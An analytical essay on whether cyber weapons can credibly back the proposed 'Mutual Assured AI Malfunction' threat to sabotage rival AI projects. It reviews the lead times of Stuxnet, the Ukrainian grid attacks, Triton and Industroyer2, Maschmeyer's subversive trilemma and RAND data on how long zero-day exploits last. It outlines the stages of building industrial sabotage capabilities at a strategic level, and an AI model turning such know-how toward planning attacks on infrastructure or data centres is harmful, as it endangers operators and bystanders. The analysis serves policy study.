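# Transitory cyber weapons and the reliability of threatened sabotage of AI projects

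## The proposed threat and the weapon behind it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for stopping any one country from using artificial intelligence to dominate the rest. It appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper says states should threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it gets too close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

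The plan calls for cyberattacks early, well before bombing. It therefore depends heavily on cyber weapons, which are an odd basis for a standing threat. A state may need a long time to build one, and the weapon works only against a particular target in its present configuration. It can also stop working before anyone has used it.

### What triggers sabotage, and what comes after

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics, set the threshold for sabotage at an "intelligence recursion", which is AI research carried out by fully autonomous AI systems rather than by human researchers with AI help. They picture a rival state using a huge number of AIs to build the next generation of AIs. This threshold would come before any finished superintelligence. A state that completed a recursion first might get so far ahead that it could build weapons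 capable of undoing nuclear deterrence, and no rival could safely trust its promises. Or it might lose control of what it had made, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

They think states can start from a somewhat ambiguous threshold and sharpen it by talking to each other. But they concede that a threshold as ill-defined as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed test) would not shape anyone's behaviour.

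Under the proposal, once a project crosses the threshold, rival states respond in escalating steps. They begin covertly, by spying on the project and degrading its training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. If that fails, they take more severe measures, up to physical damage that disables the data centres. The 2025 paper therefore calls on states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects.

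Hendrycks and Khoja think the means to sabotage AI projects already exist. Data centres for frontier AI are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily, security at most laboratories was in their view "remarkably lax" in September 2025, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also expect no bureaucratic reluctance, since cyber commands prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when little is at stake. Others, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone.

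Because of what goes into cyber weapons, a stock of them is not much like an arsenal of finished weapons that are ready to use.

### The parts of a cyber weapon

In *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, Benincasa (2026) describes cyber capabilities as assemblages of technical and human components rather than discrete weapons. The technical components are a flaw and three things an attacker builds around it.

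- A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. If the maker of the product does not yet know of the flaw, it is a zero-day. A vulnerability goes away when the maker issues a patch, a change that removes it, and the target installs that patch. It also goes away if the target simply switches to another product.
- An **exploit** is code or a technique that makes use of a vulnerability. It depends on the flaw, but it can also fail while the flaw is still there, because an update has changed something else that the exploit relied on.
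- **Access** is a covert foothold in the target's network from which an attacker can act. It ends when defenders find it, and it can also end by accident, when somebody replaces the machine it sat on.
- The **payload** is the part that produces the effect, such as stopping or damaging equipment. It fails when the equipment changes.

A cyber weapon, then, is the combination of exploit, access and payload that can harm a particular target.

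Suppose a prankster wants to stop the office coffee machine from brewing on some future Monday. The storeroom window has a catch that doesn't fully close (the vulnerability), and he can open the window by lifting the frame while pushing (the exploit). Once inside, he tapes over the latch of the back door so that he can return later (the access). He has also worked out which buttons reset the timer on that model of machine (the payload). If a carpenter mends the catch, the prankster can't get in through the window, but he can still use the back door. If a cleaner peels off the tape, even without knowing about the prank, the prankster loses that access. If the office buys a new coffee machine, he can still reach it, but the buttons he learned will do nothing.

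Engineers can state a missile warhead's yield in advance in physical units. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) points out that code has no such measure, because the harm a payload does depends on the target. An attacker who means to damage physical equipment therefore needs precise, current intelligence on how the target has set up its machines.

A payload directly affects a computer, and indirectly affects whatever the computer controls or the people who rely on it. According to a 2009 National Academies report on cyberattack, the indirect effects of such weapons almost always matter more than the direct ones. For an AI project, the direct effect might be a corrupted training run, and the indirect effect is lost time, which is the attacker's entire purpose. A payload can work exactly as designed and still barely delay the project, for example because the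 staff had saved a good copy the night before.

The human components of a cyber weapon are easy to overlook. The Atlantic Council's *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021) divides the work behind a capability into vulnerability research and exploit development, payload development, technical command and control, operational management, and training and support. Only the first two produce the code that people usually mean by "cyber weapon".

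### Why cyber weapons are transitory

The political scientist Max Smeets gave the fullest account of what follows from this in *A Matter of Time* (2018). He argued that cyber weapons are transitory, meaning that they can cause harm only for a limited time. This limit applies to how long the weapon works, so a weapon that expires in a month could still do permanent damage.

His argument starts from the life cycle of a flaw. A programmer or engineer introduces the flaw, usually by mistake, and someone finds it and writes an exploit. At some point the maker learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, the maker issues a patch, and the owners of affected systems install it. The flaw has to exist before anyone can exploit it, and the maker cannot patch a flaw it does not know about, but otherwise these events can happen in almost any order, with any amount of time between them. Owners often install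 patches late because they first want to test that the patch will not break other software. An exploit is useful to an attacker from the day it is ready until the day the target fixes the flaw, regardless of when others do.

Smeets then developed six propositions on why some cyber weapons last longer than others. They tie a weapon's useful life to the type of vulnerability, the access and the payload, and also to the characteristics of the attacker and the defender. The mechanisms are not mysterious:

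- **The flaw.** Chip makers test whether a chip does what it should, and cannot test for everything it should not do. A hardware flaw can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and replacing hardware is slower than updating software.
- **The access.** A foothold that depends on one software flaw is at the mercy of one patch. An attacker who is good at fooling employees can get back in after the patch.
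- **The payload.** Code that copies files quietly gives defenders little to notice. Code that breaks things announces that something is wrong.
- **The attacker.** Skilled groups disguise their tools and use them sparingly. The hackers known as the Equation Group had stayed hidden for about 14 years when security researchers exposed them in 2015. An attacker who shares an exploit with careless partners can expect to lose it soon.
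- **The defender.** Organisations differ in money, in skill, and in whether anyone senior cares about security.

Some of these factors would work against a saboteur targeting an AI project near the threshold. The payload has to break or delay something, so it would be noisy. The defender is rich and has strong reason to become careful, even if it was lax in 2025. But the saboteur would presumably be a major power, and Smeets concludes that transitoriness benefits great powers over smaller ones. He also suggests that transitoriness may help explain why states have deployed cyberweapons so much less than espionage tools.

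Missiles in storage also age, but slowly and in ways that their owner can inspect. In the late 2010s the newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old, and the Department of Energy ran a programme of simulations to keep the ageing stock dependable. Better defences can also make a missile less useful over time, so the difference between missiles and cyber weapons is partly one of degree. Smeets holds that it is also one of kind, and this seems right, because a target country can disable a cyber weapon by installing a software update, even without knowing that the weapon exists, but cannot do the same to a missile in its silo.

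Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* adds that anyone can instantly share an exploit in a text file, and that the flaws being exploited are often in widely available commercial software. Other people may therefore be looking at the same flaw, and some of them will report it. Benincasa sees reporting flaws as one of the most plausible routes to cyber "disarmament" in practice.

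Stockpiling copies of a cyber weapon doesn't make an arsenal more reliable either. According to CIRSD's *The Invisible Costs of Cyber Weapons*, military power grows with the number of identical tanks, and producing them generally costs more than the research, whereas for cyber weapons research and development is "almost everything". A second copy of an exploit is free but adds no capability. If one missile in a hundred is a dud, the other 99 still work, but one patch disables every copy of an exploit. A state that wants a reserve therefore has to develop separate weapons that rely on different flaws and different footholds.

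A cyberweapon can remain useful after its first use. Most attacks exploit flaws that the software's makers have already patched, because many owners have not installed the patch. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, agree that a cyberweapon works only while its flaw exists, which is usually a short time, but they question the common view that it can be used only once. The target must first detect the attack, then find the flaw, analyse the weapon's code to learn how to recognise it, and create and install a patch. The attacker may strike again in the meantime. *Cyber Warfare* treats a cyber weapon as a modular system whose main element is the attacker's own network of controlled machines. On that view, an attacker who loses one exploit can replace it and continue.

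These objections show that a capable organisation can still mount attacks after any one of its weapons stops working, which is consistent with Smeets's argument. A cyber command with good people will nearly always be able to attack something, but a threat against a named project requires a weapon that works against that project when it is needed. If that weapon no longer works, even a talented staff has to build another.

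### What a conditional threat needs

A conditional threat ("if you do this, we will do that") is meaningful only if someone can see that the rival has done the forbidden thing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a world of mutual sabotage threats stays stable only with high visibility into AI projects and high potential for sabotage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. Their paper judges that visibility and the potential for sabotage were probably both high in 2025, because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but that both could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep non-state groups from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects.

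Given that visibility, a threat that rests on a cyber weapon needs five further things.

1. **The capability exists in time.** *Cyber Warfare* gives separate dates to the start of design, the completion of the weapon and the moment when its payload can fire. Only the third date counts. Lead time, the span from the decision to build until a state can use the capability, has to fit into whatever warning the state gets.
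2. **It survives the wait.** Nobody can schedule the rival's crossing of the threshold. The weapon may have to sit in place for months or years with its flaw unpatched and its foothold unnoticed.
3. **It fits the target on the day.** The project will have bought new machines and rewritten software since the attacker last looked, and may have moved the important work to another site.
4. **It causes enough delay.** The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 planned for many months, took down almost 60 substations and cut off more than 230,000 people, as Smeets recounts. The power was out for several hours.
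5. **The rival believes it beforehand.** A weapon that works but that nobody believes in can still damage a project. It cannot deter one.

How much delay is enough depends on how fast a recursion runs. David Abecassis, a critic of Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that it could take days to weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. A saboteur would then have time to act, but a two-week interruption would be a small delay. Two weeks would matter much more if the recursion took only days to weeks, but the weapon would have to be in place and working already.

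MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds a similar dependence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium, which its members would enforce by airstrike if necessary. That plan assumes that outsiders can monitor and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it there would forestall smarter-than-human systems. An airstrike, however, doesn't depend on which version of a program the target runs.

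### Denial and punishment

A threat can deter a rival from starting a project by convincing it that the project will fail, which is deterrence by denial, or that the project will leave it worse off even if it succeeds, which is deterrence by punishment. For example, a locked gate keeps people off a lawn by denial, and a fine does so by punishment.

MAIM relies mainly on denial. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, while MAIM rests on preemption, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Because states disrupt the project before it can threaten them, Hendrycks and Khoja can say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. For punishment to work, the target of a retaliatory cyberattack has to work out who did it and tell it apart from the usual background of intrusions. Smeets illustrates that background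 with the 188 "high-level" attacks that Britain's cyber security chief counted over three months.

Denial is harder than punishment in another respect. A state that wants to punish can choose its target and timing. If its weapon against the rival's ports has stopped working, the one against the railways may still work, and next month may serve as well as this one. Smeets makes a related point about cost: a state can use the same capability against an adversary's vital assets wherever that adversary attacks, but it has to build capabilities against militarily relevant targets for each area of possible conflict and maintain them more constantly. A denial threat against an AI project has one target and a limited window, so if the weapon stops working, the state cannot attack something else instead or delay for long.

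Denial has a second weakness, which Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues raised against MAIM. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or goes ahead and a rival sabotages it. Defying the threat therefore risks little more than the money spent in the meantime, so a determined state might as well go ahead, and it has more reason to do so the less likely the sabotage is to work.

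Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against such a state. It makes a recursion riskier than other ways of developing AI, so it may steer the rival towards safer methods. It also forces the rival to spend on hardening its project against intrusion and damage, which leaves less for research. A rival that hardens its project while refusing to negotiate also shows its intentions, after which other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

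That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the threat depend more on the physical attacks at the top of the escalation ladder, because a rival that hardens its systems has better odds against the cyber weapon.

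## How long a sabotage capability takes to build

A state that wants a working cyber weapon on the day a rival's AI project crosses the threshold needs to know how far in advance to start building it. Governments don't publish the schedules of secret programmes, but security firms and researchers have analysed several sabotage operations against industrial plants and dated enough of the pieces to give a rough answer. The visible work took from a couple of months to several years, and most serious attempts at physical damage took about a year or more.

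### The stages of the work

Building a sabotage capability starts with learning the target. In a February 2011 dossier on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, the security firm Symantec noted that every plant has its own configuration of the small industrial computers that run its machinery. The attackers would therefore have needed the design documents first, which an insider may have stolen or earlier spyware may have copied.

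Gaining access, nominally the next step, overlaps in practice with learning about the target, because much of what an attacker needs to know exists only inside the target's network. Attackers typically gain limited access first, read what they can, and use what they learn to go deeper.

Attackers then build the payload for the target's particular equipment. Stuxnet, the extreme case, checked for a precise number of machines in a particular combination that, according to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, only Iran's enrichment programme could match.

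The fourth stage is rehearsal. Symantec thought Stuxnet's makers would have had to set up a copy of the plant's control equipment to test their code. The prankster targeting the office coffee machine would likewise buy that model and practise on it at home.

Placing the weapon is the last step, and it can be quick. Every copy of Stuxnet contained a log of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The first infection came between 12 hours and 28 days after the programmers finished a version, with a median of 26 days.

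Some of this work can happen in parallel. Before choosing a target, a state can build general parts such as exploits for common software, tools for staying hidden and code that wipes disks. It can also keep improving how the weapon gets into the target's systems after the weapon is in use. The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through the project files of the plant's own engineering software and exploited no flaws in Windows. By January 2010 its makers were signing part of it with a stolen digital certificate to make it look legitimate, and in March 2010 they added a new Windows exploit. But they had to know the equipment before they could finish the payload, and they could rehearse the payload only after writing it.

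Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs three months to gain access to a target, six months to study it from inside, six months to write the payload, two months to rehearse and one month to place the weapon. Done one after another, these stages take 18 months. If four months of the payload work are general enough to do during the access and study stages, the total falls to 14 months. Hiring more programmers would not shorten it much further, because nine of those months are spent on access and study.

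### Five operations and their dates

The table gives dates for five operations, with "est." marking estimates. The second column gives the date of the first trace of work or access that outsiders found or inferred, so the decision to start came earlier in every case.

| Operation | First sign of work or access | Date of use | Intended effect | Actual effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
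| Stuxnet | November 2005 (est.) | In circulation by November 2007 (est.); later versions June 2009 to May 2010 | Secret damage to centrifuges at Natanz | Loss of about 1,000 centrifuges (est.) | An antivirus firm reported it in June 2010 |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | May 2014 | 23 December 2015 | A blackout and a slow recovery | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
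| Industroyer | May 2014, or December 2015 for the new work (est.) | 17 December 2016 | A longer blackout, probably with damage to equipment (est.) | One substation offline for 75 minutes | Staff switched to manual control |
| Triton | 2016 or earlier (est.) | August 2017 | Probably physical damage to a petrochemical plant (est.) | A safe automatic shutdown | The owner investigated and found the malware |
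| Industroyer2 | February 2022 at the latest | Set for 8 April 2022 | A blackout, with wiped computers to slow recovery | None | Defenders found it before it ran |

### Stuxnet

Estimates of how long Stuxnet took to develop differ by a factor of ten. Symantec guessed that the full cycle took six months and five to ten core developers, not counting testers and managers, and labelled its whole scenario as speculation. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) puts the development time at five years.

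The five-year and six-month estimates may measure different things. The attackers seem to have registered control servers for the earliest known version in November 2005, and somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. The last known version dates from April 2010. Five years is therefore roughly the length of the whole campaign, including a long period when an early version was already circulating. The closest thing to a lead time is the two years from 2005 to 2007, plus however long the attackers had worked before they registered the servers. This assumes that the 2007 copy could already do damage. Six months is plausible for producing one version once the team knew the plant.

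VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. By then the June 2009 version had been spreading for almost a year, and a malware scanning service had held a copy of an earlier version for 31 months without anyone recognising it. Symantec thought the attackers had probably completed their initial attack before anyone discovered Stuxnet.

The damage is harder to determine. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and suggested that Stuxnet might be the reason. Centrifuges of that type also break down on their own, so Stuxnet may not have caused every loss.

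Experts disagree much more about whether this significantly delayed Iran, even though it was the best-resourced cyber sabotage on record. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in June 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence for a serious setback was weak and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the period. It seems reasonable to treat two years as an upper bound, because the administration had an obvious interest in a high number, while Barzashka was working from inspectors' reports that anyone can check.

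### The Ukrainian grid, twice

The hacking group Sandworm carried out both attacks on Ukraine's grid. Researchers and Western governments link the group to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Maschmeyer reconstructed the timelines from forensic reports and from interviews in Ukraine.

On 12 May 2014 the group sent malicious emails to staff at Ukrainian energy companies, and somebody opened an attachment. By October, five months later, the hackers had found a flaw in the software that operators use to control physical equipment. They then spent 14 months learning how to run the equipment.

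On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, the attackers disconnected substations by entering commands by hand, flooded the power companies' phone lines with calls, and 90 minutes later wiped the affected computers. Maschmeyer counts about 30 substations, roughly half of Smeets's figure. Staff at the Soviet-era facilities switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The outage affected less than one per cent of the population and cut Ukraine's electricity supply that day by about 0.015 per cent.

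The attackers were also lucky to get that far. Maschmeyer found that all the affected companies had noticed the intrusion months before the blackout, but none had acted on it.

The next attack used malware called Industroyer, which was more automated. Dragos, an industrial security company, judged that it could in theory cause a few days of outages across several sites. It could also have done lasting physical damage by disabling protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault destroys it.

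Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a cyberattack took one substation near Kyiv offline. The grid company had learned from the previous year's attack and restored power in 75 minutes. The hackers also tried to disable the relays but failed because they had entered the wrong network addresses. A thorough rehearsal on the same equipment would probably have exposed that mistake.

Maschmeyer says this second operation took 31 months, but he counts from the emails of May 2014. The additional work took 12 months. The 31-month figure is more relevant to a state planning a first attack on an unfamiliar target, while a state that has already attacked a similar target might use the 12-month figure.

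### Triton

The Triton malware targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The security firm FireEye reported in 2019 that the intruders had been in the victim's networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation engineers used to program the controllers.

In August 2017, some of the controllers registered a fault and safely shut down the plant after the intruders tried to reprogram them. The owner investigated and found the malware. FireEye judged in its first report, in December 2017, that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while still developing the ability to do physical damage. If so, they lost more than a year's work by experimenting on the live plant.

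### Industroyer2 and the value of old code

Sandworm targeted the Ukrainian grid again in 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The Slovak security firm ESET (2022) and CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, analysed the attempt together and named the malware Industroyer2.

According to CERT-UA, as reported by Security Affairs, the attackers first got into the company's network no later than February. On 23 March they compiled the malware, turning their source code into a finished program. They scheduled the blackout for the evening of Friday 8 April, 16 days after compiling the malware.

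Reused code shortened the payload stage. The 2016 version could communicate with equipment through several protocols, and the new version used only one. INCIBE's *INDUSTROYER2 malware used against Ukrainian energy supplier* describes the new version as a variant adapted to a single target and use. Makrakis's *Industroyer2* examines another copy, which the attackers compiled about two and a half hours before the one ESET described. That copy had settings for three sets of equipment, while ESET's had eight. So once Sandworm knew what equipment it was targeting, it could apparently produce a new version in hours.

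Forescout, another security company, concluded that even the original Industroyer's code for that language was very probably a modified version of a publicly available program.

The old code was less help with the other stages. CERT-UA found that the attackers had customised the malware for each substation (Paganini, 2022, *Russia-linked Sandworm APT targets energy facilities in Ukraine with wipers*), so somebody had to collect the details of each one. Forescout noticed a function for discovering such details that the finished weapon did not use, and suggested that the attackers may have used it earlier to study the target. The attackers also had to get from the company's office network into the one that controls the substations, and Dark Reading's *Russian Group Sandworm Foiled in Attempt to Disrupt Ukraine Power Grid* says it is unclear how they did it.

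Less than six weeks passed between the end of February, the latest possible start according to CERT-UA, and 8 April. That is a minimum, because the start could have been earlier and Sandworm had already had the basic code for more than five years.

The attack failed because the defenders found it in time. CERT-UA neutralised it with help from ESET and Microsoft, and MITRE's *Industroyer2* (2023) records no impact. Before the 2015 blackout, by contrast, the Ukrainian companies that noticed Sandworm did nothing. The attackers' reuse of earlier tools may have helped the defenders in 2022, since analysts had been studying Industroyer for five years and ESET had already found one of the disk-wiping tools on 14 March, in an attack on a Ukrainian bank. Or Ukraine, being at war, may simply have been watching its networks more closely.

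### Reading the dates as lead times

These intervals only approximate lead times. They start too late, because the first trace investigators find is usually an email or a registered server, and by then the attackers have already recruited people and picked a target.

But the dates may also overstate the build time, because a saboteur with no deadline can finish a weapon and wait to use it. Maschmeyer writes that Sandworm "needed" the last 14 months before the 2015 blackout to learn how to operate the equipment, but it is hard to tell from forensic evidence whether a team is still learning or waiting for an order. With a deadline, the same team might have been faster, or it might have made more mistakes.

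The sample is also skewed. The public knows about these operations because somebody detected them or because they caused a blackout. Investigators can't date a weapon that nobody found, or an operation that its planners abandoned after two years because they never gained access to the target.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer argues that a more capable state that did all this faster would lose some intensity or control. He says an attacker wants speed, intensity and control, but improving any one of them tends to make the others worse, which he calls the subversive trilemma. Speed is how quickly an operation produces an effect after it starts. Intensity covers how severely the attack affects each target and how many targets it affects. Control covers both the system the attacker has broken into and what happens as a result.

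The trade-off comes from working in secret through a system that somebody else designed and owns. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the system, so it makes mistakes and the owner is more likely to notice. An attacker who wants a bigger effect has to get into more machines or more sensitive ones, which also raises the risk of discovery. Being careful takes time, so an operation that maximises both intensity and control will, he says, tend to move at "a glacial pace".

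He tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. He judged control by whether the victim discovered the attack early, whether it produced its effect, how quickly the victim recovered, and how much damage it did to bystanders. Besides the two blackouts, the operations were these:

- In 2014 hackers spent about two months preparing to wreck the computers of Ukraine's election commission. They missed the fact that the commission had backups, and it restored its systems before polling day.
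- NotPetya, in June 2017, took about six months. It spread by itself and destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, at a cost of about half a per cent of the country's annual output. It also reached organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's own state oil company.
- BadRabbit, in October 2017, used largely the same code as NotPetya but took 12 months, because Sandworm added ways to contain it. It hit about 200 targets and achieved nothing much.

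The comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit is the best evidence for the theory, since the same group changed one thing and lost what the theory predicts it would lose. Two versions of Stuxnet allow a similar comparison. The March 2010 version had more ways of spreading than the June 2009 version, and it accounts for 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec traced. Three months after its release, VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet on computers in Belarus, far from Natanz. The attackers seem to have lost their secrecy because the newer version spread further, although Symantec warns that it recovered few samples of the 2009 version, so the percentages may mislead. Industroyer2 also fits the theory, since its attackers tried to cause an intense effect quickly and were discovered.

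The 2016 blackout is less convincing evidence for the theory. It took longer to prepare than the 2015 one and had less effect, and Maschmeyer counts it as support because the hackers were aiming for something more destructive. By that reasoning, almost any failure supports the theory, since one can say the attackers were too ambitious or too hasty. An attack that was fast, severe and well controlled would count against it, and none of the eight operations discussed here was all three. But Sandworm ran five of the eight, mostly against one country, so this is a small test.

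### Is the trade-off built in?

Jason Healey, who helped set up the first American joint cyber command, accepts the trade-off but not all of Maschmeyer's conclusions. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, Healey (2022) argues that the trade-off should include secrecy as a fourth quantity, because some attackers care about it far more than others, and that bomber crews in the Second World War faced much the same choices. He also thinks Maschmeyer undervalues attacks that hit thousands of organisations through one shared flaw, as well as the cumulative effect of many small operations. He adds that states may have held back so far because the stakes were low.

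Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argued that cyber operations depend on secrecy, since an operation that the victim notices too early usually fails outright. He contrasted this with bombing, because a bomb explodes with the same force whether or not the victim knows it is coming. Even if high stakes lead a state to drop all restraint, it still has to get into the system and make it do what it wants. He concluded that cyber operations become less attractive as a goal becomes more important and more urgent.

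That conclusion is awkward for MAIM, under which states would use cyberattacks to stop what they see as their most important and urgent threat.

A more recent objection comes from Neslony (2026), who has more than 20 years' experience in American offensive cyber operations. *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* argues that the trade-off between speed, control and intensity describes how US Cyber Command built its force and is "not a law of physics". Most of the force's roughly 6,200 people can only use tools that others have made. A few dozen can build and adapt tools during an operation, and he says only they consistently deliver all three qualities together. He wants to turn their skills into automated tools, increasingly with AI, so that the force can respond to a crisis in 30 minutes.

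Neslony has seen operations that Maschmeyer can't, so his evidence deserves some weight, although readers can't check it. But his examples are operations such as locating a hostage's captors, which require information rather than lasting damage. He puts the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the attacks on Ukraine's grid in a separate category of operations against hardened targets, which take "months or years of development". Attacking a guarded AI project is much more like sabotaging Iran's centrifuges than rescuing a hostage. Neslony also says that footholds in an adversary's network are fragile and often unusable when they are needed.

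A saboteur in that position needs intensity, because a brief interruption achieves little. It also needs control, because something like NotPetya might reach the rival's data centres but could just as well reach the attacker's own, along with hospitals in 60 other countries. If the trilemma holds even roughly, the state has to give up speed and do the slow work long before the threshold.

Maschmeyer allows that cyber sabotage might be worth trying despite its poor odds between nuclear-armed rivals such as the United States and China, where open force is too dangerous. But because the gains are small, he thinks they are likely to matter only if the two sides are closely matched and neither is growing exponentially. In the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear, one side would be growing exponentially.

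### From power plants to AI data centres

These operations hit a power grid, an enrichment plant, a petrochemical plant and many office computers, and an AI data centre has something in common with all of these targets.

An AI cluster should be easier to study than an enrichment plant in some ways. It runs largely on widely sold chips, network equipment and operating systems, so an attacker can buy the same products and study them without going near the target. An attack should also be easier to rehearse, because a state with large AI projects of its own already has something close to a replica, whereas Iran's rivals had to recreate part of an enrichment plant.

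Standard equipment can also make a successful attack bigger. Maschmeyer expects standardisation to make large-scale physical effects easier to achieve, though he thinks the danger of losing control would remain. Healey (2025), in *Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?*, gives the example of ships that share a flaw, where a cyber operation that can disable one ship might disable the whole flotilla. The same could be true of thousands of identical servers. But the attacker's own data centres may well contain the same servers, and once the rival has analysed the attack, it can use the flaw in return.

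Other parts of an AI project are custom-built, as in a factory. Laboratories write much of their own training software and keep changing it, and engineers set up the industrial power and cooling systems for each building. To sabotage these parts, an attacker still needs months of study from inside the network, and may have to study a second data centre separately.

The attacker also has to learn how the staff would recover. Ukraine's election commission had backups, and the country's grid operators could throw switches by hand, so the hackers who got into their computers failed to do lasting harm. An AI developer's saved copies of a model could limit the harm in the same way.

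Saboteurs of AI data centres may also have had little practice. Sandworm attacked the same country's grid three times in seven years, and it still got addresses wrong the second time and was caught the third. No comparable public record exists of states sabotaging AI data centres, so outsiders have no past cases that show how long preparation takes. Healey warns that results vary enormously even between operations that look identical, and that it is hard to tell in advance which will fail.

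A planner might reasonably assume that a first weapon against a particular AI data centre would take a year or more to build, and a later version against similar equipment a few months. These are judgements from a handful of cases, and AI tools that speed up the work could lower both figures. A state that waits until the threshold to begin a year's work would finish in time only if the recursion were slow. If the recursion takes a few months, the state has to have the weapon in place before the recursion starts.

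## How long an unknown software flaw stays usable

A state that has to place its weapon before a recursion starts must write the exploits even earlier, and they may stop working before they are used. The best public evidence on how long exploits last is a 2017 study of a real private stock by the research organisation RAND. Based on its figures, a single exploit will usually still work after a year, but if a weapon needs four, there is only about an even chance that all of them will.

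### How a stored exploit dies

A stored exploit can become useless when somebody else reports the flaw and the maker patches it, or when the target changes products. The maker can also remove the flaw unknowingly while rewriting the code for unrelated reasons.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study, examined 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits belonged to a private research group that sells to governments, which they call BUSBY to hide its identity. By March 2016 the stock looked like this:

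- Other people had found and published 75 of the flaws. In 69 cases a patch or security notice followed. In the other six somebody had mentioned the bug on a mailing list, on a blog or in a book, perhaps without realising that it was a security problem.
- Rewrites had removed 21 flaws from the current version of the product.
- BUSBY had published eight itself, in some cases because it thought somebody else was about to find them.
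- The public still did not know of 66 flaws in current products, or of 13 in products that their makers no longer maintained. Nobody will ever patch those 13, so Ablon and Bogart call them "immortal".
- BUSBY was still checking the remaining 24.

Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the code was rewritten, and that discovery of the flaw by others was a less common cause. In BUSBY's stock, discovery was more common than rewrites, and would be even if all 24 unresolved cases turned out to be rewrites.

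The list does not record cases where a target stopped using a product, because customers often did not tell BUSBY what they meant to attack. The figures therefore describe how long a flaw survives in general, and it may disappear from a particular target much sooner.

A flaw may stay usable longer where owners don't upgrade their software, because a rewrite leaves the flaw in older versions. Ablon and Bogart mention that old code tends to remain in use in industrial control systems. In an AI data centre, the power and cooling equipment may therefore keep its flaws longer than the training software, which the laboratory constantly rewrites.

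### Before and after the patch

EternalBlue was a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. In March 2017 Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen copy of the exploit. EternalBlue did its greatest damage after the patch and the leak. In May it powered WannaCry, a program that spread between computers around the world and locked their owners' files, and in June Sandworm used it in NotPetya. NotPetya could also reach patched computers by using stolen passwords, but WannaCry relied on owners who still had not installed the patch after two months. Herr, Schneier and Morris note in *Taking Stock* (2017) that organisations often put off patches for months or longer.

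A saboteur can't count on an AI project being slow to install patches. Ablon and Bogart point out that attackers need zero-days mainly against targets that patch diligently, since already known flaws work against other targets. A rich project that expects sabotage will presumably patch diligently, so an exploit may stop working there within days of a patch's release.

Attackers often start using a flaw before its maker releases a patch. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch (Kutscher 2026).

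An average like this can hide a wide spread. If attackers started using one flaw 40 days before its patch and two others 5 and 14 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days, even though two of the three patches came out before any attack on the flaws they fixed.

The figure of minus seven days is also weak evidence of how long a stored exploit lasts. Mandiant can only count flaws that attackers used and somebody noticed, which excludes everything a state is holding in reserve. The date of an exploit's first known use doesn't show how long its owner had already had it. The figure does show that installing every patch on the day it appears won't keep out an attacker with a good zero-day.

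### RAND's estimates

Ablon and Bogart tracked 127 exploits from the day BUSBY found the flaw until someone else made it public. A quarter of the flaws were public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter were still not public after 9.53 years. The mean time until a flaw became public was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

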